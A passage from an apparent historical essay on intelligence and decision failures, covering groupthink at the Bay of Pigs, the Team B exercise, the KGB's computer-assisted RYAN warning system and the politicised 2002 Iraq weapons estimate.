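Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, wrote in his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy* that the government should act only after it had "exhausted every conceivable alternative". He said little in the large meetings and later reproached himself for it. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a party and told him that the president had made up his mind and that Schlesinger should not push the matter further. Janis considered this a clear case of mindguarding.

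Rusk's deputy, Chester Bowles, called the plan "profoundly disturbing" in a *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)* (1961). Bowles sent it to Rusk, who did not take it to Kennedy. At a meeting on 4 April, Senator William Fulbright, whom Kennedy had invited, spoke against the invasion. The president's other advisers there supported it.

Janis therefore recommended that a leader hold back his own view at first and ask everyone for objections. Separate groups should work on the same problem, members should discuss it with trusted colleagues, and outside experts should challenge the group. Someone should play devil's advocate against the favoured option. After a tentative decision, the group should hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts. Several of these remedies require telling more people about the plan, which Bissell was trying to avoid.

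Janis contrasted the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Many of the same men handled the crisis, but Kennedy stayed away from some meetings and had subgroups argue opposing cases. They again had to keep a secret, and they kept it for about a week while consulting specialists on the Soviet Union.

### How well the theory has held up

Textbooks and newspapers eagerly took up the idea of groupthink, but psychologists were much slower to test it. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis asked why there had been so little empirical research on it.

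In an early experiment in 1977, Matie Flowers had teams of students act as school officials dealing with a crisis. She trained some leaders to state their own solution early and others to invite ideas. Teams with the more open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the facts available to them. Whether team members were friends or strangers made little difference.

Later laboratory work followed much the same pattern. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews studies in which a leader who promoted a preferred answer tended to narrow the discussion, but cohesion, the condition Janis thought most important, had no consistent effect. Case studies supported the theory somewhat better. In work Esser describes, Philip Tetlock compared leaders' public statements in the cases Janis attributed to groupthink with those in the cases Janis considered good decisions. Leaders in the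 groupthink cases discussed issues more simplistically and praised their own side more, as predicted, but they weren't more hostile to their opponents, which was the third prediction.

This evidence doesn't settle what happened in 1961. Students who meet for an hour have little to lose by disagreeing, and a leader's public statements may reflect the speechwriter's thinking more than the discussion in the meeting. But experiments have repeatedly failed to find the theory's main element, so the theory needs other evidence, which for the Bay of Pigs has to come from documents.

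Roderick Kramer, who studies organisations at Stanford, reviewed the declassified papers, memoirs and oral histories that had appeared since Janis wrote. He concluded in 1998 that Janis had overstated the group's influence and understated that of politics. In his view, Kennedy judged the options mainly by how they might harm him politically, and particularly wanted to avoid looking responsible for a loss.

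There is good evidence for this. Kennedy would have had to disband a brigade that President Eisenhower, a celebrated general, had set up, and some 1,500 angry exiles would have told everyone about it. The Taylor committee told Kennedy that the need to use the brigade quickly or disband it had created pressure to approve the operation, according to the draft record, *Meeting with President on May 16, 1961* (1961). Kennedy also ordered several reassessments and kept the right to cancel until the last day, which does not fit well with an illusion of invulnerability. His team had been in office for less than three months and had hardly had time to become cohesive.

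In *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998), another psychologist, Bertram Raven, proposed a "runaway norm", a shared standard of behaviour that grows more extreme as members of a group try to live up to it. In Kennedy's circle, the standard might have been toughness. This explanation fits the mood of the meetings, but so do most of the others.

### Doubters who kept quiet and doubters who weren't there

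In Janis's account, the doubters were in the room but stayed silent. Kirkpatrick's findings suggest that many of the most useful doubters were never there. A leader can deal with silence by inviting criticism, but that doesn't help when the doubters have been excluded, because people can't object to a plan they don't know exists.

The evidence supports each account for a different kind of doubt. Schlesinger, Bowles and Rusk worried about the political and moral damage the invasion would do, which they were well placed to judge, but they either kept quiet or failed to get their concerns across. The number of Cubans likely to revolt was a factual question, and the people who knew most about it weren't at the meetings. Neither account explains the mistake about deniability, since everyone who read a newspaper could see the problem. Kramer's emphasis on politics is more convincing there.

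Secrecy also made advisers less likely to voice doubts. An adviser who doubted the estimate of an uprising could not ask a Cuba specialist for a better one. The Joint Chiefs had access to the plan, but they could not have their staffs check the final version because the planners presented it only orally.

The Joint Chiefs had expressed doubts in writing, but politely. In February they gave the Trinidad plan a "fair chance" of ultimate success, provided local support developed. Brigadier General David Gray, who led their review, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that "fair" had meant roughly three chances in ten. Kennedy's circle seems to have taken the phrase as encouragement.

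The analysts might have changed nothing. Kirkpatrick pointed out that existing intelligence studies on Cuba gave clear warning, and the planners could read them. Amory said he knew of nobody in the CIA who had opposed the operation beforehand, though few on his side of the agency had known enough to oppose it. But Kennedy never heard from anyone who knew both the plan and the evidence and had no stake in the landing. On 13 April he asked for a last opinion on the brigade and got it from Colonel Jack Hawkins, the Marine who had helped prepare the brigade. Hawkins's confident telegram largely ended Kennedy's doubts.

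Kirkpatrick recommended that the Board of National Estimates, or a body equally separate from secret operations, evaluate every major plan of this kind. According to a CIA history, the survey angered the few senior officers allowed to read it. Bissell's side wrote a long rebuttal that blamed decisions made elsewhere in Washington. The agency kept the survey secret until 1998. But Amory recalled that under Dulles's successor, John McCone, no sizeable operation went ahead without comments from his analysts, who could now ask the operators "how many assets have you really got".

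### Team B

Kirkpatrick wanted analysts to check the operators, but by the mid-1970s critics of the CIA thought the analysts needed checking too. Each year the agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that American forecasts had repeatedly been too low. He had a point about the 1960s, when the Soviet Union built more long-range missiles than the estimates had predicted.

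The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens, asked President Gerald Ford in 1975 to let outsiders write a competing estimate. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved the experiment in May 1976. Three outside panels received the secret data available to the CIA's analysts. Two studied air defence and missile accuracy and caused relatively little controversy. The third, usually called Team B, studied Soviet intentions.

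Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the rival team. The other members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator; Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official. According to the team's own report, the organisers deliberately chose people with a "more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies held.

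The panel worked through the autumn while the CIA's analysts, Team A, drafted the regular estimate. When the two sides met to argue in November, the CIA sent some fairly junior analysts, who had to debate people with decades of experience in government. Anne Cahn's critical history, *Killing Detente* (1998), describes the analysts as doing badly in the argument, but their performance is better evidence about debating skill than about Soviet missiles.

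Team A concluded that the Soviet Union wanted strong forces for fighting a nuclear war, and some advantage if it could get one. But it thought Soviet leaders did not count on being able, within ten years, to devastate the United States without being devastated in return. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, wanted superiority to dominate the world, and might expect to have enough of it within the decade to act much more aggressively. Team B accused the CIA of relying too much on what satellites could count and of assuming that Soviet generals thought like Americans.

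Photographs of missile silos could not settle this disagreement, because both sides accepted most of what they showed. Team B's handling of missing evidence was more troubling. The panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, yet it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one, rather than treating the lack of evidence as a reason to doubt that such a system existed.

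The *Boston Globe* reported on the exercise in October 1976, before it was finished. On 26 December the *New York Times* described the grim new view of Soviet aims, less than four weeks before Jimmy Carter, who planned to pursue arms control, became president. Nitze, Pipes and others from the panel were also active in the Committee on the Present Danger, a new group campaigning for higher defence spending. An exercise meant to test a secret estimate was now being used in a public argument, and most of the public could not read either side's report.

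Some of the forecasts can now be checked. Team B thought the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet arms purchases had hardly grown since the mid-1970s. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agencies' own estimates from 1974 onwards had also overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. If Team A's estimates were also too high, moving them closer to Team B's did not make them more accurate.

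Soviet intentions are harder to check. John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for a 1995 Pentagon study and concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. Pipes's defenders can reply that Warsaw Pact plans found after the Cold War involved the early use of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Soviet officers studied how to fight such a war. Team B was right to take their writings on the subject seriously, but it inferred too much about what the political leaders wanted from what their generals prepared for.

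Pipes argued in *Commentary* in 1986 that nobody had meant the panel to be balanced. The CIA had already made the case for one side, and Team B's job was to make the best case for the other. That is a reasonable defence, but it works only if a neutral judge hears both cases, and the experiment had none. A Senate committee that reviewed the experiment in 1978 supported competitive analysis in principle but criticised the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. A second outside panel, with members who thought the CIA too gloomy, would have been a cheap way to find out how much the conclusions depended on who chose the members.

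### Appointing someone to disagree

A devil's advocate is cheaper than a rival team and adds little risk of a leak, since one person already on the access list can do the job. Israel's military intelligence set up a unit for this purpose after it failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. Its officers may challenge the prevailing assessment and send their papers directly to senior decision-makers.

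Janis himself worried that the role of devil's advocate could become a ritual. President Lyndon Johnson used to greet his aide Bill Moyers, who had doubts about Vietnam, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone knew what Moyers would say, and Johnson could feel he had heard the other side.

Experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, published in 2001, give some support to this worry. Groups that faced a sincere dissenter produced more original ideas than groups that faced someone playing devil's advocate. People who heard the role-player tended to think up more arguments for the view they already held. In 1961 the CIA did not need a devil's advocate, because Kent's board had put its sincere doubts in writing eleven weeks before the landing.

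## Project RYAN: the KGB's computer-assisted warning of nuclear attack

In the late 1970s, the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, began trying to calculate when the United States might start a nuclear war. It called the project RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad watched for signs of preparation, experts fed figures into a computer, and the results went to the Politburo, the small committee that ruled the country. RYAN was much closer to a machine advisor than Bletchley Park or the CIA's analysts had been.

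The evidence on RYAN comes mainly from three sources, which do not always agree. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) is a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the panel that had asked for Team B. Officials released it in 2015 but withheld many passages. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry that worked on RYAN with the KGB. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, smuggled out KGB telegrams and later published them.

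### Why the KGB wanted a computer

Soviet leaders in 1980 remembered June 1941, when Germany's invasion caught them unprepared. The United States was now planning missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, and NATO intended to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners seem to have calculated that the Pershing IIs could hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning, though by American figures Moscow was out of range.

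The KGB reportedly told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance between the two countries without a computer model. The advisory board dated the model's first use to 1979.

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He made warning of a nuclear attack their top priority abroad. A special institute had to write the first instructions by November, although its staff asked for more time, and some field officers thought the instructions were poorly conceived. A year later Andropov became leader of the Soviet Union, and so became the main user of the warnings he had ordered.

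### The balance of power as a number

According to the advisory board, the model held 40,000 weighted elements covering the military, economic and political factors that Soviet experts believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

The program expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent and preferred 70. If the figure fell below 40 percent, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the figure was 45 percent. The Politburo reportedly received the results every month.

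A score of 39 would have meant only that the Soviet Union was weak. The KGB's analysts had assumed from the start that weakness would tempt the United States to attack, and the computer could not test that assumption.

The score would also have been easy to shift. If the experts had correctly put Soviet strength at 45 but overstated American strength by an eighth, at 112.5 instead of 100, the score would have been exactly 40% instead of 45%.

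### Watching for signs of an attack

The other half of RYAN looked for preparations for an attack. It began with a list of indicators, and by October 1983 the KGB had filled seven binders with candidates. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) includes many sensible ones, such as missile submarines leaving port in a hurry or crews taking nuclear weapons out of storage. It also lists official cars parked at the White House in large numbers, former presidents arriving in Washington, and officials all leaving a dinner unexpectedly. By 1986 the list had 292 indicators, and East German intelligence reported that its own work covered 226 of them to some degree.

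Moscow then told its stations abroad what to look for. The telegram that the London station received in February 1983, which Gordievsky later published, listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to check how much blood was held in blood banks and to watch the heads of churches and banks. They had to report every two weeks even if they found nothing new. The KGB thought it would have seven to ten days between a preliminary NATO decision to attack and the attack itself.

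At headquarters, staff compared the incoming reports with the list. In July 1984 the KGB created a new division for this work. Lev Shapkin, a KGB general, described it to the East Germans at a meeting recorded by Markus Wolf, who ran their foreign intelligence, in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984). Shapkin said the KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYAN, 50 of them in the new division, where about 15 people would keep watch around the clock.

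Wolf's note also describes the secrecy rules. Officers in the field received tasks drawn from the list of indicators, but not the list itself. This protected the list and discouraged officers from sending back stock phrases. Before raw reports reached the staff who monitored the indicators, other officers were to remove anything that could identify the source. Both rules made sense as protection, but they prevented field officers from seeing how their reports would count and the monitoring staff from seeing where those reports came from.

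Shapkin knew the indicators could mislead. About a third of American nuclear forces were always ready to fire, so a real surprise attack might produce few of the listed indicators. Many of them could also appear when nobody was planning an attack.

The last step was a monthly summary of signs of a surprise nuclear attack. In the summary for October 1986, the KGB included tighter police measures in seven countries, from France to Japan, even though it attributed them to the threat of terrorism.

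### Reporting what Moscow asked for

By 1983 the KGB officers in London who worked on RYAN did not believe an attack was coming. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken, according to the advisory board. They suspected that their station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports about Western military preparations to satisfy the demand for them.

The reports continued anyway. The station reported a local campaign for blood donors because it matched something Moscow had asked about, and in March 1984 headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. That same month the station chief had an officer report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The station had found the story in a British newspaper but sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message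 after listening to the BBC.

KGB stations had to report alarming information whether or not they believed it. Headquarters took the reports as confirmation and demanded more. Gordievsky, quoted by Schaefer and colleagues, called this "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment".

Unlike cruder kinds of politicization, RYAN did not require anyone to order an officer to lie. The campaign for blood donors was real. But Moscow had asked only for signs of war, and it had no comparable records of how often British hospitals appeal for blood in peacetime.

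Secrecy about sources made this worse, because a newspaper story that reached RYAN without its source looked like secret intelligence. The British had the opposite problem when they disguised decoded Enigma messages as agents' reports, and some readers trusted them too little.

Most of the detailed evidence for this loop comes from London, and much of it probably from Gordievsky. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, gave a duller account, describing RYAN as a stream of regular reports that one country or another did not intend to bomb the Soviet Union in the next few days.

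### How a few inflated reports can set off an alarm

An invented example shows how such reporting could affect a weighted score. Suppose headquarters tracks five signs, and stations rate each one from 0 (normal) to 1 (what they would expect just before an attack). The computer multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. A total of 50 points sets off an alarm.

| Sign | Weight | Honest rating | Points | Inflated rating | Points |
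|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile forces preparing to fire | 30 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Leaders moving to shelters | 25 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Ministries working late | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Blood drives | 15 | 0.4 | 6 | 1.0 | 15 |
| Hostile newspaper articles | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | | 30 | | 54 |

The honest ratings add up to 30 points, well short of an alarm. Then officers who know what headquarters wants exaggerate the three vaguest signs, and the total rises to 54. The computer has added correctly, but the two signs most closely tied to a real attack have not changed.

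Headquarters now asks every station to look harder for movements by leaders. Officers find that a minister has left early for the countryside, and they raise the rating for leaders' movements from 0.2 to 0.4. This adds five points, bringing the score to 59. To someone who sees only the total, the second month seems to confirm the first.

### Able Archer and the war scare of 1983

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised ordering nuclear strikes. That year it used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and simulated moving NATO's forces through each stage of alert. Relations with the Soviet Union were already terrible. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Gordievsky recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases.

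The advisory board concluded that Soviet military leaders may have seriously feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. All flights except reconnaissance stopped for a week, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board thought the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), which had fought for 12 years to get the board's review released, took it as proof that the war scare was real.

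The historian Simon Miles disagrees. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he argues that RYAN was still a research project during Able Archer. About a month earlier, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, had told the East Germans that nobody had yet made the central decisions about it. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance, and their best spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo held an emergency meeting about the airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram in the archives.

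Miles also points to the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was a false alarm, and the General Staff immediately accepted his judgment. Commanders who expected an attack any day would probably have been slower to dismiss the warning.

Miles has the better case on RYAN. It is unlikely to have pushed Soviet forces towards war that November, because its designers were still arguing about which indicators to use and the top-priority cables from London came four months after the exercise.

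It is harder to establish whether anyone in Moscow was afraid. Andropov was ill and away from the Kremlin, the KGB's archives remain largely closed, and retired generals had reasons to deny that they had panicked. Miles explains the military measures as a show of readiness and a normal response to a large NATO exercise. That may be right, but moving nuclear weapons out of storage is worrying even as a show of readiness. The advisory board admitted that it could not gauge how deep the concern went.

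Soviet leaders were probably more afraid of falling behind than of an imminent attack. In July 1981, two months after his speech to the KGB conference, Andropov privately told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to win without fighting.

Two formal American intelligence estimates in 1984 stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. The advisory board objected to the estimates' confidence even more than to their conclusion. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation and judge both how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The possibility that Soviet leaders were truly frightened deserved attention even if it was unlikely, because dismissing it by mistake could do great harm.

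Some people who needed this information also lacked it. The American officers in charge of Able Archer saw signs of the Soviet alert and chose not to respond in kind. The board thought they were right but had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them what such signs might mean. Analysts revised their view in 1988, but they put the revision in an annex to a tightly held assessment not written for policymakers.

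### What the computer contributed

The public record contains neither the KGB's program nor any of its output. The scores of 60, 40 and 45 all come from the advisory board, which had not seen the individual data elements and often qualified its description with "reportedly". The board used American simulations to estimate what the model might have shown. Gordievsky also described a large computer model of the balance of power, but he said it was in the Ministry of Defence, and it is unclear whether he and the board meant the same model.

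The East German files make the technology look less advanced. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign in them that anyone had ranked the indicators, given them numerical weights, or set a threshold at which together they would count as a warning. Shapkin told the East Germans that, in Soviet experience, badly planned computer projects might never be put into practice. In 1986 officials still thought the technology needed significant improvement.

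Both accounts could be true, because the KGB may have had a working model of the balance of power while it struggled to computerise the signs of an attack. The advisory board believed that items like the blood-donor report went into the database, but no public document shows that any of them changed the score.

It is also unclear how seriously the Politburo took the results. The advisory board suspected that a number would appeal to Politburo members, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. But Vadim Zagladin, a senior Communist Party official, noted in 1985 that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet attacks, and he thought Soviet systems deserved the same suspicion. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had ever made contingency plans based on the model.

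The monthly summaries in the East German files run from August 1986 to April 1989. One covers the 1987 Able Archer exercise and correctly describes NATO as having "simulated" the change from peace to war. Schaefer and colleagues had no such summary for November 1983.

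## Pressure on the answer: the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

KGB officers in London reported blood drives because Moscow wanted signs of war. Critics say American intelligence agencies similarly told their leaders what they wanted to hear about Iraq. In October 2002 the agencies told Congress and President George W. Bush that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American and allied forces invaded in March 2003, and inspectors then found no significant stockpiles and no active programmes. In a letter quoted by the Arms Control Association, a commission that Bush appointed told him the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

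### Three weeks in September

Four Democratic senators, not the White House, asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' formal joint judgment with dissents recorded. They sent their letters between 9 and 17 September, while Bush was seeking authority from Congress to use force. The agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons, and their last thorough joint assessment dated from December 2000, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. When Senator Richard Lugar pointed out that the president had no estimate either, CIA director George Tenet replied that he saw the president six mornings a week.

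The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts that had succeeded Sherman Kent's board, wrote the estimate in three weeks. An Energy Department analyst told the committee that the process normally took four to six months, with several meetings and "a little bit of blood on the floor". This time the drafters copied much of the text from earlier papers. A State Department analyst disagreed with the judgment on Iraq's drones but never joined the Air Force's dissent from it, which he attributed to the speed of the process. A CIA analyst wished that someone had qualified the sentence about Iraq "vigorously" seeking uranium in Africa. That sentence relied on reporting that turned out to be based on forged documents.

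The committee concluded that haste had caused only minor errors. Most of the analysts agreed, and they were probably right, because the main judgments were already in the papers they copied from.

Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also judged that it had biological weapons, mobile plants to make more, and perhaps 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) rejected the nuclear judgment, seeing at most a limited effort. The Energy Department agreed that Iraq had restarted the programme but denied that some aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were part of it. The other agencies that agreed considered the tubes "compelling evidence".

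On 4 October the CIA published a public version of the estimate, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The secret text, the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version dropped "We judge that" and opens with "Iraq has continued". The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the cuts phrase by phrase. They include an admission that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. The public version said that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but omitted that these included the government's main experts on nuclear technology. The Senate committee found that dropping the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to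 the public.

Members of Congress could read the full text under guard, but few did. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. An INR analyst complained to the committee that the summary didn't properly reflect "what was in the back of the book". Congress voted to authorise the war on 10 and 11 October. When the National Security Archive (2004) requested the estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text.

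### A source the analysts could not question

Nearly everything the agencies believed about mobile germ factories came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball. He told German intelligence he had worked on such factories. The Germans passed summaries of his interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent about a hundred reports based on them to other agencies. The Germans refused to let the Americans interview him, saying he disliked Americans.

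DIA considered it Germany's job to check the source. CIA analysts accepted the source's stories largely because they fitted what the analysts already believed, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report. The commission, which President Bush appointed and Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb chaired, also found that a steady run of items in the President's Daily Brief could look like confirmation when every item came from one source.

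Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that the factories exist, and thinks a witness is three times as likely to describe one if they exist as if they don't. Four independent witnesses would raise the odds to 81 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), but four reports from the same man would raise them to little more than 3 to 1, because if he is lying in one report, he is probably lying in all of them.

The only American official known to have met Curveball before the war was a Pentagon doctor working with the CIA, who thought Curveball had a hangover. On 4 February 2003 the doctor read a draft of the speech that Secretary of State Colin Powell was to give at the United Nations the next day. He emailed his doubts to a CIA official, who replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, later said that he had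 also warned Tenet and his deputy, but both denied it. None of these doubts reached Powell, who was trying to remove weak evidence from his speech.

The CIA finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made the story up to bring down Saddam Hussein.

Material from another source appeared in the estimate and Powell's speech even though officials had already declared the source a fabricator. The agencies had no uniform rule for recalling a bad report. Ultra's liaison units logged every message and collected it again, so they would have found it easier to recall one.

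Secrecy about sources caused a different problem in Britain. According to Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence, specialists on the Defence Intelligence Staff objected that the government's September 2002 dossier was too certain about chemical weapons. Their managers told them that a new report, which the specialists weren't allowed to see, settled the matter. MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, withdrew that report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. Butler thought the specialists, who were the people most likely to notice that the report was wrong, should have seen it.

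### How the nuclear specialists lost the argument over the tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at great speed to separate out the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. Energy Department specialists thought they were bodies for an 81-millimetre rocket. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as rocket tubes Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, agreed with the Energy Department.

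Everyone agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in a centrifuge if it modified them. The CIA told senior policymakers about the disagreement but also stressed this consensus. The consensus sounds like support for the CIA's view but isn't, because the fact that Iraq could use the tubes in a centrifuge doesn't show that it intended to.

The CIA also had support from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, which considered the tubes a poor choice for rockets. This made the CIA more confident, but the center's rocket analysts had not known the specifications of Iraq's own 81-millimetre rocket. At the meeting on the estimate, the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite images backed the CIA and DIA. Neither specialised in centrifuges, but both counted toward the "most agencies" that agreed.

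When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story. The commission complained that the analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove. They were suspicious because they had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than they had thought, and they did not want to underestimate it again.

The secrecy rules put the doubters at a disadvantage once the dispute became public. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Energy Department scientists knew this was wrong, but their analysis was secret, so they couldn't publish a reply.

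After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets. The CIA had been right that the specifications seemed needlessly strict for a rocket. Iraqi engineers had tightened them partly because their boss demanded quick results and the lead production engineer was afraid of being blamed for rejected tubes or parts.

### Orders, questions and hints

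The crudest way to politicize analysis is to order a change. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) describes being a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005, when a general who was about to speak to the president sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph showing that attacks were rising. She printed the new version for him.

No inquiry found that political pressure had shaped the estimate. The Senate committee reported in 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce or pressure analysts into changing their judgments on Iraq's weapons. Analysts "universally" told the WMD Commission that political pressure had never made them change a judgment. In Britain, Butler found no deliberate distortion, though he thought the government's dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence and had left out warnings about how thin it was.

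Repeated questioning is harder to judge. Vice President Dick Cheney and his staff visited the CIA several times to ask about Iraq. The committee accepted that analysts expect hard questions and had not felt pressured by the visits. But three Democratic members added that the CIA's ombudsman, who handled complaints of politicization, had called the "hammering" of analysts worse than anything in his 32-year career. Asking a question repeatedly can improve the answer, but it biases the analysis if officials do it only when they dislike the answer, because the answers they like then get less scrutiny.

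Officials can also leave the analysis unchanged and cite only the parts they like. In 2008 the Senate committee compared what Bush's officials had said in public with what the agencies had told them. Statements about weapons mostly matched the intelligence, though speakers left out the disagreements. Statements suggesting a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda did not match it. Most of the committee's Republicans opposed the report and pointed out that Democrats had made similar claims about the weapons.

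Finally, analysts may work out what their readers want without being told. The email about Curveball comes close to showing this, although the CIA official who wrote it wasn't changing a judgment. He had decided that a serious doubt about a source was hardly worth pursuing because the decision for war had made it irrelevant.

Slate thought the WMD Commission's account of the tubes was enough by itself to refute its finding of no politicization. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) found more evidence against that finding deep in the commission's report. Two CIA analysts had lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. This happened after the invasion, so it can't have shaped the estimate, but it does suggest that doubters in that office had good reason to keep quiet.

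### Did the pressure change the estimate?

Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Middle East at the time, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the inquiries had looked for the wrong thing. They asked analysts whether anyone had directly pressured them, but few analysts would admit to giving in to pressure or even notice its effect if it was gradual. He thought the administration had already decided on war and wanted material to justify it. It kept asking about links with al-Qaeda, so analysts spent their time on that question. According to Pillar, no policymaker asked him for an assessment of what Iraq would be like after an invasion until a year into the war. He had commissioned such work himself, and it predicted a long and violent struggle between Iraq's communities.

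In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner tried to explain when leaders pressure intelligence agencies to change their conclusions. A leader who has publicly committed to a disputed policy needs the agencies to back it, because voters think the agencies know secrets. Rovner argued that this happened in 2002, when estimates that had been full of caveats became much more certain despite little new evidence.

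The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied intelligence failures for the CIA, was less persuaded. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had such weapons. The belief predated Bush's presidency and was a sensible conclusion to draw about a dictator who had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme and obstructed inspectors. Jervis thought that better work would have made the analysts less certain without changing their conclusion. But he accepted that the political atmosphere had probably made them more confident and discouraged them from reconsidering.

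The timing supports Jervis on the central judgment, because the CIA settled on its view of the tubes in 2001, well before the White House began arguing for war. Officials pushed hardest on the al-Qaeda question, yet CIA analysts still doubted that Iraq and al-Qaeda were working together, which also counts against a strong version of Pillar's view.

Pillar and Rovner better explain what happened afterwards. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited suspect sites and found no banned programmes. Analysts mostly treated this as further proof that Iraq was good at hiding things. If they had considered the question open, they would have seen it as a reason to review the estimate. Political pressure isn't needed to explain their original mistake, but by early 2003 correcting it would have meant telling a president with an army on Iraq's border that the main public reason for the war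 might be wrong.

### The dismissals of 2025

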